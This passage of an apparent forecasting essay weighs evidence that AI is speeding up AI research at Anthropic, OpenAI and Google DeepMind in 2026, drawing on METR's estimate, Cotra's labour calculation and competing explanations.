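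It was also the easiest part to foresee, because the chips OpenAI used in early 2026 had been designed years before and were already on sale. Outsiders didn't know when OpenAI would go back to larger runs or whether those runs would succeed.

OpenAI got past the pause without waiting for a new transistor material. Those who stress hardware limits could still argue that the pause may have been a hardware problem, because training across hundreds of thousands of chips strains memory and the connections between chips. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why its earlier attempts failed, but if hardware was the cause, the difficulty was in making many existing chips work together.

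### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that do research could make both loss and capability much less predictable. The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speedup was only 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

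Cotra calculated how much faster the research itself must be going. Suppose training compute usually grows at rate c and algorithms improve at rate a, both on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles to 2a + 2c while compute still grows at c, algorithms have to improve at 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times the old rate. She puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3. The factors in the earlier effective-compute calculations, 3.75x a year for hardware and investment together and 2.7x for algorithms, give 3.3.

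Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speedup, she assumes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Because new improvements also get harder to find, she settles on about 10 times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Their figure is an impression and hers depends on a very simple model, so the agreement between them is only mildly reassuring.

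Anthropic's capability scores may have started rising faster simply because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI did. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time weren't good enough.

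These explanations lead to different forecasts. Reinforcement learning would raise each company's rate of progress once, while research done by AI could keep raising it, because better models would do more of the work on their successors. If Anthropic's progress speeds up again in 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much weaker. For now, outsiders can't judge between the explanations without the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, which the company said "could accelerate other AI developers".

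Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Things may have changed within weeks, or the two statements may be about different things. The October report is the better evidence because it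 rests on an index and a count of code changes, but it is weak evidence about later models.

Naam also found a gap between benchmarks and companies' own work, which gives some reason for doubt. Even for the same models, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times those Google observed. Models so much weaker at real research than at tests would have to help in other ways, such as running very many short experiments, to double a company's rate of progress.

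A doubling would matter more to a forecast than almost any change in chips. Each year at double speed brings every later milestone a year closer. Two such years would shift the dates by about as much as a ten-year halt in hardware progress would if spending kept growing. Pachocki thinks a burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to it. Developers could still fit a scaling law to each new recipe and predict the loss of their next large run, but they would replace recipes faster, so a forecast for 2036 based on 2026 recipes would be too pessimistic.
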